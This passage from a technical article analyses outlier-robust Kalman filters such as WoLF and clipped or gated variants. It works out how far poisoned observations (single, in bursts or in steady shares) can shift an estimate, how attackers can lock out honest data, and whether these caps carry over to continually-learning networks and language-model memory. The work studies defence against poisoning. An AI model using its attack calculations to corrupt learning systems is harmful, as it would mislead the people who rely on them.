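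These steps reproduce the ordinary filter in a different algebraic form when w = 1, and ignore the observation when w = 0. No step needs repeating, so the amount of computation grows with the size of the state at the same rate as in the ordinary filter.

Duran-Martin and colleagues propose three weighting functions. The inverse multi-quadratic weight falls smoothly as the residual grows:

W = (1 + ‖e‖²/c²)^(−1/2),

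where ‖e‖ is the length of the residual and c is a soft threshold. At a residual of c, W² is one half. The Mahalanobis version has the same formula but measures the residual in standard deviations of the noise, replacing e with R^(−1/2)e. This matters when some sensors are noisier than others. The threshold version is a form of hard rejection: the weight is 1 if ‖R^(−1/2)e‖² is at most c, and 0 otherwise.

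These weights are closely related to those used to compute a Huber estimate by repeated reweighting. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026) describes Huber's method, heavy-tailed noise models and WoLF as forms of the same idea, in which the weight depends on the residual. Duran-Martin and colleagues also derive the Mahalanobis weight from a model in which each observation has its own unknown noise level. In one dimension, with a suitable prior and ignoring the uncertainty in the prediction, the most probable noise variance given the residual is r(1 + e²/c²), which is the variance that WoLF uses.

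Unlike a filter that only clips the correction, WoLF also adjusts its uncertainty. If the reservoir filter receives an observation 100 units off, WoLF leaves the variance at about 0.105, whereas the ordinary filter lowers it to 0.095, as if the observation were informative. An operator watching the uncertainty would see a small sign of trouble. The extra uncertainty also raises the gain for the next observation.

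### The caps in the reservoir example

The table shows how far a single observation shifts the estimate under four rules, starting from the reservoir filter's steady state (P = 0.105, gain 0.095). The noise variance is 1, so the first two WoLF weights are identical. The threshold version's cutoff is a residual of 3 (c = 9).

| Residual | Ordinary filter | Residual clipped at 1.5 | WoLF, smooth weight, c = 1.5 | WoLF, cutoff at 3 |
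|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.068 | 0.095 |
| 1.58 | 0.150 | 0.143 | 0.075 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.285 | 0.143 | 0.062 | 0.285 |
| 10 | 0.951 | 0.143 | 0.023 | 0 |
| 100 | 9.51 | 0.143 | 0.002 | 0 |

Under clipping, the cap is the gain times the threshold, 0.095 × 1.5, or about 0.143. For WoLF's smooth weight, replacing r with r(1 + e²/c²) in the gain gives a shift of

Pe / (P + 1 + e²/c²).

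This peaks at 0.075 when e = c√(1 + P), or about 1.58. Beyond that point, a larger error does less damage.

The most damaging observation is therefore a plausible one. Its residual of 1.58 puts it 1.5 standard deviations from the prediction, and about 13% of honest observations are at least that far out. No test of individual observations could reject it without also rejecting much honest data.

WoLF's cap is about half the clipping cap, but part of the difference comes from discounting clean observations. At c = 1.5, W² averages about 0.76 on clean data, so the filter loses roughly a quarter of the information in that data. If WoLF runs on clean data for a while, P settles near 0.12 instead of 0.105, and the cap rises to about 0.085. A larger c would waste less information but also allow larger shifts.

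Of the robust rules in the table, the threshold version has the highest cap, 0.285, which an attacker reaches just inside the cutoff. Duran-Martin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a tracking problem, where an observation's influence under the threshold version peaked near the cutoff and exceeded the maximum under the smooth weight. Lowering the cutoff to 1.5 would reduce the cap to 0.143, but the filter would then reject about 15% of clean observations.

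An attacker who controls inputs as well as outputs can do more. In the earlier slope problem, y = bx + v, WoLF's largest possible shift at an input of x is

Pxc / (2√(1 + Px²)).

With the same P and c, the cap is 0.075 at x = 1 and 0.232 at x = 10, and it approaches 0.243 as x grows. A larger input can therefore roughly triple the cap but not remove it. The most damaging observation is still only 1.5 predicted standard deviations from the prediction.

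### What the robustness theorem covers

Duran-Martin and colleagues measure robustness with the posterior influence function. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the filter's distribution for the state after a genuine observation y and its distribution when a false observation yᶜ replaces y. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. By their definition, a filter is outlier-robust if this divergence has an upper limit over all possible values of yᶜ.

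Their Theorem 3.2 has two parts:

- The ordinary Kalman filter is not outlier-robust, because its posterior influence function has no upper limit.
- WoLF is outlier-robust for any weighting function for which both W and W²‖y‖ stay bounded as y varies. All three of the proposed weights meet this condition.

The ordinary filter's uncertainty is the same after either observation, so the two distributions differ only in their means. The divergence between them is proportional to the squared distance between the observations, which the attacker can make as large as they like.

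For WoLF, the divergence has three parts, and the proof bounds each one. The false observation can add only a limited amount of certainty, because W is bounded. It can move the mean only a limited distance, because the shift depends on W² times the residual, which is also bounded. It cannot leave the filter less certain than before, because W cannot be negative.

Suppose the honest observation exactly matches the reservoir filter's prediction. Replacing it with an observation 100 units away gives a divergence of about 476 in the ordinary filter. In WoLF with the smooth weight and c = 1.5, no replacement gives a divergence above about 0.03.

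The definition changes only one observation and keeps all earlier ones the same. The proof therefore treats the prediction ŷ and the uncertainty P as fixed, and the size of the bound depends on them. The inputs, which enter through H, are also fixed. If earlier observations were false too, the prediction has already moved, and the theorem only limits how much further the next observation can move it. It doesn't limit the total effect of two or more false observations.

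Earlier observations can change the cap. If an attacker sends the reservoir filter ten absurd values in a row, WoLF gives them almost no weight, but its variance P grows by 0.01 each time, from 0.105 to about 0.205. The eleventh observation can then shift the estimate by up to about 0.140, nearly twice the original cap. Ruckdeschel's clipped filter does not have this weakness, because its uncertainty does not depend on the observations and b can stay fixed.

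### The tracking experiment

Duran-Martin and colleagues tested WoLF on the standard problem of estimating an object's position and velocity in a plane from noisy reports of its position. They ran 500 trials of 1,000 steps each, with two kinds of bad data. In one version, the noise followed a Student-t distribution with 2.01 degrees of freedom, which often produces extreme values. In the other, each report had a 5% chance of being centred on twice the object's true coordinates, as a software bug or data-entry error might cause.

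They compared WoLF with the ordinary Kalman filter and two robust filters that repeat a calculation several times for each observation. One, by Wang and colleagues (2018), tries to detect and reject outliers. The other, by Agamennoni and colleagues (2012), estimates the noise covariance as it runs.

With Student-t noise, both versions of WoLF tracked the object more closely than the other filters, and neither the rejecting filter nor the covariance-estimating filter clearly improved on the ordinary one. With displaced reports, WoLF and the rejecting filter tracked the object correctly, but the ordinary and covariance-estimating filters did not.

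| Filter | Running time, Student-t noise | Running time, displaced reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kalman filter | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| WoLF, smooth weight | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| WoLF, threshold | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Agamennoni and colleagues | 1.2 | 5.3 |

The times are multiples of the ordinary filter's. The rivals' times differ between columns because the researchers tuned the number of repetitions separately for each kind of noise.

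The threshold version of WoLF made some unusually large errors when reports were displaced. It wrongly rejected about 7% of observations, and it did not update the estimate when it rejected one. The smooth weight avoids this because it never discards an observation completely.

These results are good evidence that WoLF copes with faulty sensors with little extra computation, but much weaker evidence about poisoning. The bad reports arrived at random times, and nobody chose their values to exploit the filter. The researchers also tuned each method on the first trial by minimising its error against the true path, which a real operator would not know.

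A second experiment compared WoLF with Huber's approach on a simulated atmosphere with 100 variables. Each sensor value had a 0.1% chance of being replaced by 100. Both approaches used an ensemble Kalman filter, which represents uncertainty with a large set of simulated states. With the best threshold, a Huber-type filter did about as well as one of the WoLF versions, but its accuracy depended more on the choice of threshold. Duran-Martin and colleagues also used WoLF to train small neural networks.

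### Limitations and later improvements

Duran-Martin and colleagues list four limitations of WoLF. It is not robust to outliers in the state process, such as a sudden push on a vehicle. It assumes the user knows both the covariance R of the measurement noise and the covariance Q of the state's drift. It also assumes the state's distribution has a single peak, so it cannot represent two rival explanations of the data at once.

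Most of the later work concerns the first limitation. Liu points out that WoLF gives little weight to surprising observations even when the state has changed, so its estimate is slow to reach the new state. Liu's filter keeps WoLF's update but increases the predicted uncertainty when residuals are larger than expected. In a simulation with bursts of process noise and occasional measurement outliers, it had smaller worst-case losses than WoLF and the ordinary filter. But greater uncertainty raises the cap, so an attacker can raise it by producing large residuals on purpose. In the reservoir filter, doubling P would raise WoLF's cap from 0.075 to 0.143.

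Yang and Boyd (2025), in *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering*, address both kinds of outlier by limiting two pulls, one towards the observation and one back towards the prediction. The filter starts with x at the prediction m⁻ and repeats the step

x ← x + K σ(y − Hx) + (I − KH) ρ(m⁻ − x).

The function σ clips its input at λ_y standard deviations of the measurement noise, and ρ clips at λ_x standard deviations of the predicted state. In the first step, x equals m⁻, so the last term is zero and the result is a clipped Kalman correction. From the second step on, ρ limits the pull towards the prediction, so the estimate can move further when the state seems to have jumped.

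Yang and Boyd simulated two systems, a vehicle subject to occasional strong forces and a chain of three chemical reactors. About 10% of the process noise and 10% of the measurement noise came from much wider distributions. The table gives the root-mean-square error over one 1,000-step test run of each system.

| Filter | Vehicle | Reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kalman filter | 4.55 | 2.46 |
| WoLF | 3.50 | 1.79 |
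| Saturated filter, one step | 3.43 | 1.57 |
| Saturated filter, two steps | 3.19 | 1.25 |

The second step helps in both cases. On data without outliers, the two-step filter did slightly worse than the ordinary one: its error for the vehicle was 1.50, compared with 1.40 for the ordinary filter.

The ability to follow jumps weakens the cap, however. Yang and Boyd's search gave λ_x = 0.10 for both problems. With that value and λ_y = 1.5, a single observation can move the reservoir filter's estimate by 0.143 after one step and 0.256 after two. If the steps continued until the estimate stopped moving, there would be no cap. The pull towards the prediction reaches its limit long before the pull towards the observation does, so an observation 100 units away would bring the estimate to within about 0.3 units of that observation. In this example, λ_x has to exceed about 0.49 for there to be a cap.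 The vehicle and reactor problems need different settings, but anyone who uses this filter against poisoning should check the balance between the two limits.

A third approach adds a separate test for change. In *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025), Duran-Martin combines WoLF with a method that estimates how long ago the data's behaviour last changed. On a simulated regression with heavy-tailed noise and several real changes, the non-robust version divided the data into too many segments. Duran-Martin also applies WoLF's weighting to an exponentially weighted moving average, which is essentially the reservoir filter with a constant gain. The test data are daily returns of the Dow Jones index with a few erroneous values.

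Work on the other limitations is less directly connected to WoLF. *Outlier-robust Autocovariance Least Square Estimation via Iteratively Reweighted Least Square* (2026) estimates unknown noise covariances, using reweighting to reduce the effect of outliers. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* extends WoLF-style weights to a model that switches between distinct states and can maintain several possible explanations at once.

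Other researchers have adapted robust filters to systems with many sensors. Rejecting a whole observation because one coordinate is false wastes the other coordinates, so the thesis *Robust Filtering* (2025) develops filters that reject coordinates selectively. WoLF can also weight coordinates separately. *Robust Estimation in Fully Distributed Sensor Network in the Presence of Outliers* (Aggarwal, 2025) replaces WoLF's central processor with sensors that exchange information with their neighbours. It also derives a limit on how strongly the filter can discount observations while keeping its average error bounded.

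Reimann and Reich (2026) study the same tension in *Robust Ensemble Kalman Filtering Under Observation Noise Misspecification*. Their filter also changes the noise variance according to the residual, but it can raise an observation's precision (the inverse of its noise variance) to up to twice the normal value as well as lower it towards zero. It also shifts the residual slightly. They prove that a single observation has a bounded effect in a single update, and that the filter's uncertainty has a form of stability if the residuals have bounded second moments (a limit on their average squared size). Their simulations, which include comparisons with WoLF, show a trade-off between robustness and stability.

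The extra precision gives more influence to observations that lie close to the prediction. With a weighting function as wide as the one in the WoLF example, a single observation could move the reservoir filter by up to 0.21, with the maximum at a residual of about 1.2. Roughly a quarter of honest observations lie at least that far from the prediction.

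## Does the cap carry over to neural networks that keep learning?

The filters described so far track a handful of numbers, while a large language model has billions of weights. The same mathematics applies in principle, because a filter's state can be any list of unknown numbers. Duran-Martin traces a doctoral thesis on the subject to a question from Kevin Murphy, a researcher at Google DeepMind: "Did you know you can train a neural network with a Kalman filter?" But this takes too much computation for large networks, so they learn by simpler gradient steps, which need a different kind of cap.

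### Weights as the state of a filter

Let m be the filter's current estimate of the weights and h(m, x) the network's output for an input x. For a network with one output, the update is

e = y − h(m, x)

K = P g / (gᵀ P g + r)

m ← m + K e

Here g is the gradient, whose entries give how much the output would change if each weight alone rose slightly. A network's output does not follow a straight line as its weights change, so the filter, called an extended Kalman filter, uses a straight-line approximation around the current weights and recomputes it for each observation. Setting the process covariance Q to zero treats the ideal weights as fixed, while a positive Q lets them drift.

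An ordinary gradient step on the squared error moves the weights by ηeg, where η is the learning rate. The Kalman step replaces ηg with K, so it learns faster in directions where the covariance P shows more uncertainty.

WoLF works here unchanged, and the robustness theorem of Duran-Martin and colleagues covers the extended filter's straight-line approximation too. The gradient g now plays the part that the input x played in the earlier slope problem, so an observation with a large gradient has leverage. With r = 1 and the smooth weight, the longest shift that one observation can cause is

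c‖Pg‖ / (2√(1 + gᵀPg)),

which is always below (c/2)√λ, where λ is the variance of the weights in their most uncertain direction. As in the slope problem, even an input with an enormous gradient can't get past this limit. With c = 1.5 and a new network whose weights each have a variance of 1, it is 0.75.

This limit applies to the weights. The network's outputs may respond more sharply to changes in the weights than the straight-line approximation predicts, so the limit on the outputs is less firm.

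### What the covariance matrix costs

The matrix P has one row and one column for every weight. A network with 221 weights needs 48,841 entries, which are easy to store. A network with a million weights, tiny by current standards, needs a trillion entries, or about four terabytes at four bytes each. Duran-Martin and colleagues give the computation as order m³ for m weights, so doubling the number of weights multiplies the computation by about eight.

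Low-rank methods store a narrow matrix with m rows and r columns, often with a diagonal, and never write out the full covariance. With a million weights and r = 10, this matrix has ten million entries. Chang and colleagues published a low-rank extended Kalman filter for streaming data in 2023, and Duran-Martin's 2025 thesis includes it as one of three ways to scale up.

Another of the three lets the weights move only within a small subspace. It writes them as θ = Az + θ*, where θ* is a fixed starting point, z is a short list of d numbers and A is a fixed matrix that translates z into changes in all the weights. The method has four steps.

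1. Train the network on a warm-up dataset by ordinary gradient descent, saving the weights at regular intervals.
2. Find the d directions that best account for the saved weights, and use them as the columns of A.
3. Use the final weights as θ*.
4. Run the extended Kalman filter on z alone as new data arrive.

If d is 100, the covariance has 10,000 entries regardless of the network's size, although A still has 100 entries per weight. Duran-Martin notes that the results depend heavily on A. The third method, PULSE, therefore restricts only the hidden layers to a subspace and keeps a full covariance for the last layer. The thesis compares these methods on classifying small images of clothing with a convolutional network.

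A subspace restricts the directions in which an attacker can push the weights, but not how far repeated pushes can move them. If the warm-up data contain false observations, the attacker can also influence which directions are allowed.

### WoLF on corrupted regression data

Duran-Martin and colleagues tested WoLF on nine standard regression datasets, using networks with a single hidden layer of 20 units and between 141 and 401 weights. They shuffled each dataset, set aside a tenth for warm-up, and used that tenth to rescale the rest so that uncorrupted targets (the outputs to predict) lay roughly between 0 and 1. They then gave each remaining target a 10% chance of being replaced with a number drawn uniformly from −50 to 50. Each method predicted every target before receiving it. The score was the root median squared error, in effect the median size of the prediction errors.

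The paper gives the most detail for Kin8nm, a dataset of 8,192 examples about robot arm motion. The table compares the methods with WoLF's smooth version.

| Method | Median error | Time per observation |
|---|---|---|
| WoLF, smooth weight | 1 | 1 |
| Agamennoni and colleagues | about the same | 6 times as long |
| Wang and colleagues | about the same | 12 times as long |
| Ordinary extended Kalman filter | 3 times as high | about the same |
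| Online gradient descent | 2 times as high | 40% faster |

Duran-Martin and colleagues describe WoLF as faster and more accurate than online gradient descent on all nine datasets. Their version of online gradient descent repeats its step several times per observation. The Kin8nm figures support the accuracy claim but not the speed claim.

They also varied the share of false targets from 0 to 45% without retuning. The robust methods stayed close together, while the errors of the ordinary filter and gradient descent rose faster. Some increase is unavoidable with this score because, when 45% of the targets are absurd, the median of all the errors is about the 91st percentile of the errors on the honest targets.

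This is an easy test of resistance to poisoning. The false targets were independent, random and as likely to be far too low as far too high. Only about one in a hundred fell in the range of honest targets, so nearly all were conspicuous. The inputs were not altered. The median is also barely affected by errors on rare inputs, so a network could be badly wrong about one obscure topic and still score well. The researchers treated the ideal weights as fixed, so the gain could shrink in a way that would stop a system from tracking drift.

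A smaller experiment did allow drift. A network with 141 weights learned a curve from 1,500 observations, 5% of which had random false targets. In one version, the inputs arrived in increasing order, so the network kept meeting inputs outside the range it had learned. WoLF's smooth version was one of the two most accurate methods, and the other, from Agamennoni and colleagues, took twice as long. But every method did worst at the start of the curve, where there was too little data to tell false observations from correct ones. An attacker could look for subjects with similarly little data, such as a new or rarely used software library.

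### Clipping the residual or the whole gradient

Large networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights a short way down the gradient of the loss for each example or batch. Replacing the squared loss with Huber's changes the step from ηeg to ηψ(e)g. This caps the residual's contribution at k, but the step can still be as long as ηk‖g‖, and nothing limits ‖g‖.

In a deep network, g depends on the weights as well as the input. For example, if a network has ten layers with one weight each, all equal to 2, and its output is the input times all ten weights, then the derivative of the output with respect to any one weight is 2⁹, or 512, times the input. A modest input can therefore cause a large step even when the residual is clipped.

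Gradient clipping limits the step itself. If G is the whole gradient of the loss, Das, Nagaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Streaming Heavy-Tailed Statistical Estimation with Clipped SGD*, use the rule

clip(G) = G · min(1, Γ/‖G‖),

which keeps the direction of G but limits its length to Γ. A single step then moves the weights by at most ηΓ. Ruckdeschel's clipped filter applies the same operation to the Kalman correction.

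When the task is to estimate one number under squared loss, the gradient is the negative of the residual, and clipping it gives Huber's ψ. In the reservoir example, a learning rate of 0.095 and a clipping level of 1.5 reproduce the earlier cap of 0.143. Gradient clipping and Huber's ψ differ once the model has inputs. Suppose the estimated slope is 5, the learning rate is 0.01, and an attacker sends the earlier false observation with x = 100 and y = 0.

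| Rule | Size of the gradient | Change in the slope |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 50,000 | 500 |
| Residual clipped at 1.5 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Whole gradient clipped at 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.015 |

For regression with squared loss, clipping the whole gradient is the same as clipping the residual at Γ/‖x‖. Engineers use gradient clipping to stabilise training, but in this case it is also Schweppe's rule with a weight of 1/‖x‖, a classical method for limiting the influence of high-leverage points.

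The distinction matters even more when a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a user will accept a suggestion. In logistic regression, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), multiplied by the input. The difference between probability and outcome never exceeds 1 in size, so the unlimited influence comes entirely from the input, and a Huber threshold of 1.5 on the difference would never take effect.

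Das and colleagues describe clipping as a standard component of training for modern deep networks. Engineers usually use it to stop rare large gradients from disrupting training. They generally clip the average gradient of a batch, not each example's gradient, which makes clipping a weaker defence than the formula suggests. Suppose 99 examples in a batch have a gradient of 1 and a false one has a gradient of −10,000. The average is about −99, and clipping it at 1 gives −1, so the false example reverses the step. Clipping each example first would give an average of 0.98. Many networks also use Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient after clipping, so the limit on their step is not simply ηΓ.

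### A guarantee for heavy-tailed streams

Das and colleagues prove accuracy guarantees for clipped SGD when honest data contain extreme values. The algorithm processes one example at a time and stores only as many numbers as the model has parameters. The gradient noise must have finite variance, but its higher moments may be infinite.

Their simplest case is estimating a mean in d dimensions. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction, then after T observations the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order of

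√[(d + √d · ln(ln T / δ)) / T],

plus a term for the starting point that fades faster. The best earlier result for clipped SGD was of the order of √(d ln(1/δ) / T). With a hundred dimensions, a million observations and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the new bound is about 0.016 and the old one about 0.037, ignoring constants. Similar results hold for linear and logistic regression.

The theorem does not model an attacker. It assumes that every observation is an independent draw from one distribution, so extreme values are rare but genuine and count towards the quantity being estimated. Das and colleagues call Huber contamination a "much harder" model than heavy tails.

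The settings behind this bound would also work poorly on a poisoned, drifting stream. The learning rate shrinks roughly as 1/t, so the algorithm gradually stops following change. The clipping level grows roughly as √T, so an attacker who controls a constant share of the data would gain influence as the planned stream gets longer. The proofs also require convex losses, which excludes neural networks.

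### A memory that learns as it reads

Some language models contain a part that keeps learning while they are in use. An ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, stores information about every token it has read, so its memory grows with the text. Several newer designs compress the text into a fixed-size memory. *It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes these designs through a framework called Miras.

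Each token produces a key k and a value v, and the memory M should return v when given k. The memory may be a small network with weights W, which change by a gradient step as the model reads each token. The model's other weights stay fixed after training. The text is therefore a stream of observations, and anyone who wrote part of it supplied some of them.

Miras characterises a model by the memory's structure, the loss that it minimises, the rule for retaining old content and the learning algorithm. Behrouz and colleagues found that almost all existing models use either squared error or a simple similarity score as the loss. They built three models with other combinations, including Yaad, which uses a Huber-type loss to protect the memory from extreme tokens:

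Wₜ = αₜWₜ₋₁ − ηₜ∇ℓ₂ if ‖M(k) − v‖ ≤ δₜ

Wₜ = αₜWₜ₋₁ − ηₜδₜ∇ℓ₁ otherwise

The terms ∇ℓ₂ and ∇ℓ₁ are the gradients of the squared and absolute losses, and δₜ is the threshold between them. When αₜ is below 1, old content fades, as it does in the constant-gain filter.

Yaad clips the residual, so whether one token's influence is bounded again depends on leverage. The model rescales every key to length 1. If the memory were a single matrix, one token could then change it by at most ηₜδₜ, apart from fading. But Yaad's memory has two layers, so the gradient also depends on the memory's current weights. The model also computes δₜ and ηₜ from the input, so whoever writes the text has some influence over the cap.

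The table compares Yaad with its two sister models. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The first two scores are for versions with 1.3 billion parameters. The last score measures how well a model finds a short passkey hidden in about 8,000 tokens of synthetic noise.

| Model | Memory's loss | Perplexity, Wikipedia text | Mean accuracy, eight language tests | Passkey retrieval |
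|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moneta | Cubed error | 15.52 | 56.5% | 98.8% |
| Yaad | Huber-type | 15.18 | 56.3% | 94.4% |
| Memora | Squared error | 15.90 | 55.8% | 92.6% |

All three did better than a transformer of the same size, which had a perplexity of 18.53 and a mean accuracy of 52.3%. When Behrouz and colleagues removed Yaad's absolute-loss branch, the part that acts as a cap, its average score fell from 53.98 to 53.04. Removing the retention rule lowered it more, to 50.63.

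Behrouz and colleagues take Moneta's passkey score as evidence that its design is robust to noise. This can't be robustness in Huber's sense, because Moneta uses a cubed error, under which a residual's influence grows with its square, faster than under squared error. DeltaNet, an older model that uses squared error, also beat Yaad on this test, with 98.6%. Finding a passkey among filler text evidently depends on things other than a bounded response to extreme tokens.

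The main experiments test Yaad on language modelling, common-sense questions, long contexts and retrieval, and none uses deliberately corrupted text. They show that a Huber-type loss can work in a model with over a billion parameters without hurting its ordinary performance, but they do not test whether it resists poisoning. Yaad and the WoLF networks are also research models, so neither provides evidence about a large deployed system under attack.

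## How far can many capped observations move the model?

In the reservoir filter, clipping limits the shift from a single false observation to 0.143 units, but it doesn't limit the total shift from many of them. Only genuine observations pull the estimate back, so the damage depends on how many false observations arrive for each genuine one within the filter's recent memory.

The reservoir figures below are original calculations, not published results. Unless stated otherwise, the gain is fixed at 0.095, the filter clips residuals at 1.5, the gauge noise has a standard deviation of 1, the true level is constant, and the attacker pushes the estimate upwards.

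### A constant share of false observations

Suppose that a share ε of the observations is false and that these arrive at random among the honest ones. Each lies at least 1.5 above the current estimate, so it pulls with the maximum strength of 1.5. While the estimate is correct, honest observations pull up as much as down. Once it is b units too high, their residuals centre on −b and they pull it down with some average strength h(b). The estimate settles where the two sides balance:

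1.5ε = (1 − ε) h(b).

For a small b, h(b) is about 0.87b, because the filter leaves 87% of honest residuals unclipped. With 10% false observations, h(b) has to be 0.15/0.9, or 0.167, so b is about 0.19. As b grows, the filter clips more honest residuals, and h(b) levels off towards 1.5.

| Share of false observations | Honest pull needed for balance | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.19 |
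| 20% | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 40% | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 45% | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| 50% | 1.50 | no balance |

When 10% of observations are poisoned, the clipped filter's bias is smaller than its ordinary standard error of 0.31. The unclipped filter ended up ten units off when a tenth of its observations were 100 units too high, so clipping works well against a small share spread evenly over time. Above 10%, the bias grows faster than the share, more than doubling between 30% and 45%.

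These are balance points, and the estimate fluctuates around them. Because h(b) flattens, the estimate is pulled back less strongly after an upward swing than after a downward one, which raises the average error. By a rough calculation, the average error is about 2 when 45% of observations are false. When more than half are false, the estimate never settles. At 60%, it eventually climbs by about 0.029 per observation for as long as the attack lasts.

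The gain does not appear in the balance equation, so a filter with a lower gain reaches the same bias more slowly.

With WoLF's smooth weight, c = 1.5 and the state uncertainty held at 0.105, the bias is about 0.17 when 10% of observations are false and 0.68 when 30% are, slightly less than with clipping. To cause this much bias, the attacker has to keep each false observation about 1.58 above the estimate, which requires some knowledge of the estimate. But WoLF breaks down at a lower share of false observations than clipping does, about 46%, because its weight shrinks as residuals grow, so honest observations pull less once the estimate has moved far from them.

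### Twenty observations in a row

An attacker who can choose the timing can move the filter further by sending the false observations together. Twenty in a row move the clipped filter by up to 20 × 0.143, or about 2.9 units, nine times its standard error. In a stream of 10,000 observations, those twenty are 0.2% of the data. They would move a single Huber estimate computed from the whole stream by about 0.0035, roughly eight hundred times less.

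A burst of n observations moves the estimate by nK times the clipping threshold, where K is the gain. The effective memory is about 1/K observations, so a burst as long as the memory moves the estimate by one full threshold. Here, ten false observations are enough to move it that far, which is 1.5 units, regardless of the stream's length.

The breakdown point of one half therefore applies to the effective memory, not to the whole stream. If the attacker had spread the twenty observations evenly, one in every 500, each would have moved the estimate by 0.143, and its effect would have faded long before the next arrived.

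None of the twenty readings has to look absurd, because each needs to be only 1.5 units above the current estimate, and about 8% of honest residuals are at least that high. The attacker raises the readings as the estimate rises, and the last one is about 4.2 units above the true level.

WoLF's smooth weight reduces the shift caused by a burst of twenty observations to about 1.9. Its cap rises from 0.075 to about 0.10 during the burst as the filter's uncertainty grows.

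Some published guarantees limit the total error, but they need an extra assumption. *Robust Extended Kalman Filtering for Systems with Measurement Outliers* (Fang, Haile and Wang, 2019), which lists cyber attacks among the causes of outliers, clips the residual with a bound that adapts as the filter runs. It proves that the error stays bounded when the outliers are bounded. In the reservoir example, if no false reading can exceed the true level by more than ten units, false readings start to pull the estimate down once the estimate is more than ten units too high. A gauge with a physical range provides such a limit, though an error of ten units may still be far too large.

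### Why the estimate returns slowly

When the burst ends, the estimate is 2.9 units too high and nearly every honest residual is large and negative. The filter clips these residuals as it clipped the false ones, so at first each honest observation lowers the estimate by only about 0.14.

| Length of burst | Initial error | Honest observations needed, clipped filter | Honest observations needed, unclipped filter with the same initial error |
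|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.9 | about 30 | 22 |
| 100 | 14.3 | about 110 | 38 |

The table shows how many observations each filter needs before its error falls below 0.31. The unclipped filter corrects a fixed fraction of its error each time, so a large error takes only a little longer to correct than a small one. The clipped filter corrects a large error by a fixed amount each time, so it needs roughly one honest observation to undo each false one. If the attacker continues to supply somewhat less than half of the observations after the burst, recovery takes several times longer.

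The filter cannot distinguish this situation from a real jump in the reservoir's level, because in both cases its estimate is far from the honest readings. *Innovative And Additive Outlier Robust Kalman Filtering With A Robust Particle Filter* (2020) notes that filters built to resist bad measurements follow sudden changes in the state even less closely than the ordinary Kalman filter does.

### How an attacker can lock honest data out

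Hard rejection can make the return even slower. Suppose the filter accepts residuals up to 3 in full and ignores larger ones. A false observation with a residual just under 3 moves the estimate by about 0.095 × 3, or 0.285. After 21 such observations, the estimate is about 6 units too high. An attacker who leaves a margin for error by aiming for residuals of 2.9 needs 22 observations to move it that far.

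Honest residuals now centre on −6, so the filter accepts one only if its noise exceeds +3 standard deviations, which happens about once in 740 readings. Even if the attacker stops, the filter will keep rejecting nearly all the honest data. Over 740 readings, the reservoir's true level would normally drift by about 2.7 units, so it might move back into the gate or further away from it.

Duran-Martin and colleagues, following a classification by Wang and colleagues, call such methods "detect-and-reject" and note that these methods assume outliers carry no useful information. That assumption is wrong after a take-over, because the honest observations have become the outliers.

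Whether a filter's growing uncertainty widens its gate depends on how the gate scales residuals. WoLF's threshold version divides them by the measurement noise alone, so its gate stays at 3 even though the state variance P grows by 0.01 with each rejected observation. Many tracking filters instead divide by the total predicted spread, √(P + r), so their gate widens as P grows. The table gives the chance that each kind of filter accepts the next honest reading when the estimate is 6 units too high.

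| Readings rejected in a row | WoLF, threshold version | Gate scaled by total spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% | 0.22% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 0.13% | 5.0% |
| 200 | 0.13% | 24% |

The chance that at least one honest reading gets through reaches 50% after about 70 readings with the scaled gate and about 510 with WoLF's threshold version. When one does get through, WoLF's accumulated uncertainty gives it a large gain, so the estimate moves most of the way towards that reading. But an attacker can exploit the same gain. After 100 rejections, it has risen from 0.095 to about 0.52, and a single false reading just inside the gate can then move the estimate by another 1.6 units.

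WoLF's smooth weight does not lock out honest readings completely. With an error of 6 units, the first honest reading still moves the estimate by about 0.04, and later ones move it more as P grows.

*Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) combines both remedies for some measurements. Its filter compares each residual with the total spread and, when the residual is too large, raises the assumed noise variance instead of discarding the measurement. A one-dimensional version with a 99% threshold would let the first honest reading correct the 6-unit error by about 0.13, but a single false reading could move the estimate by up to about 0.26, nearly twice the limit under clipping at 1.5. The system still uses hard rejection for tracked image features, with a tight threshold chosen by trial and error in simulations.

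Gating also makes a take-over harder to detect. Engineers often check a filter by comparing the spread of its residuals with the spread that theory predicts. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) notes that nearly all such checks in practice use only the residuals that passed the gate, and proves that these have a smaller spread than theory predicts even when the filter's model is correct. In one dimension, a gate at three standard deviations lowers their variance by 2.7%, and a gate at 1.5 lowers it by 45%. During a lock-out, such a check would receive almost no residuals from honest data. The number of consecutive rejections would be a much better warning sign.

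### What the regret bounds guarantee

The reservoir calculations concern one simple filter. Researchers in online learning have asked how much harm k corrupted observations can do to any learner. They usually measure harm as regret, which is the learner's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, count regret only over the clean rounds. The learner knows that at most k rounds are corrupt but not which ones. Their method keeps a list of the k + 1 longest gradients so far and skips any round whose gradient is more than twice as long as the shortest on the list. At least one gradient on a full list must be clean, so the filter never passes on a gradient more than twice as long as the longest clean one. Combined with ordinary gradient descent,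 this gives a regret of at most

2DG(√T + 2k + √k + 2),

where D is the diameter of the set of allowed parameters and G is the length of the longest clean gradient.

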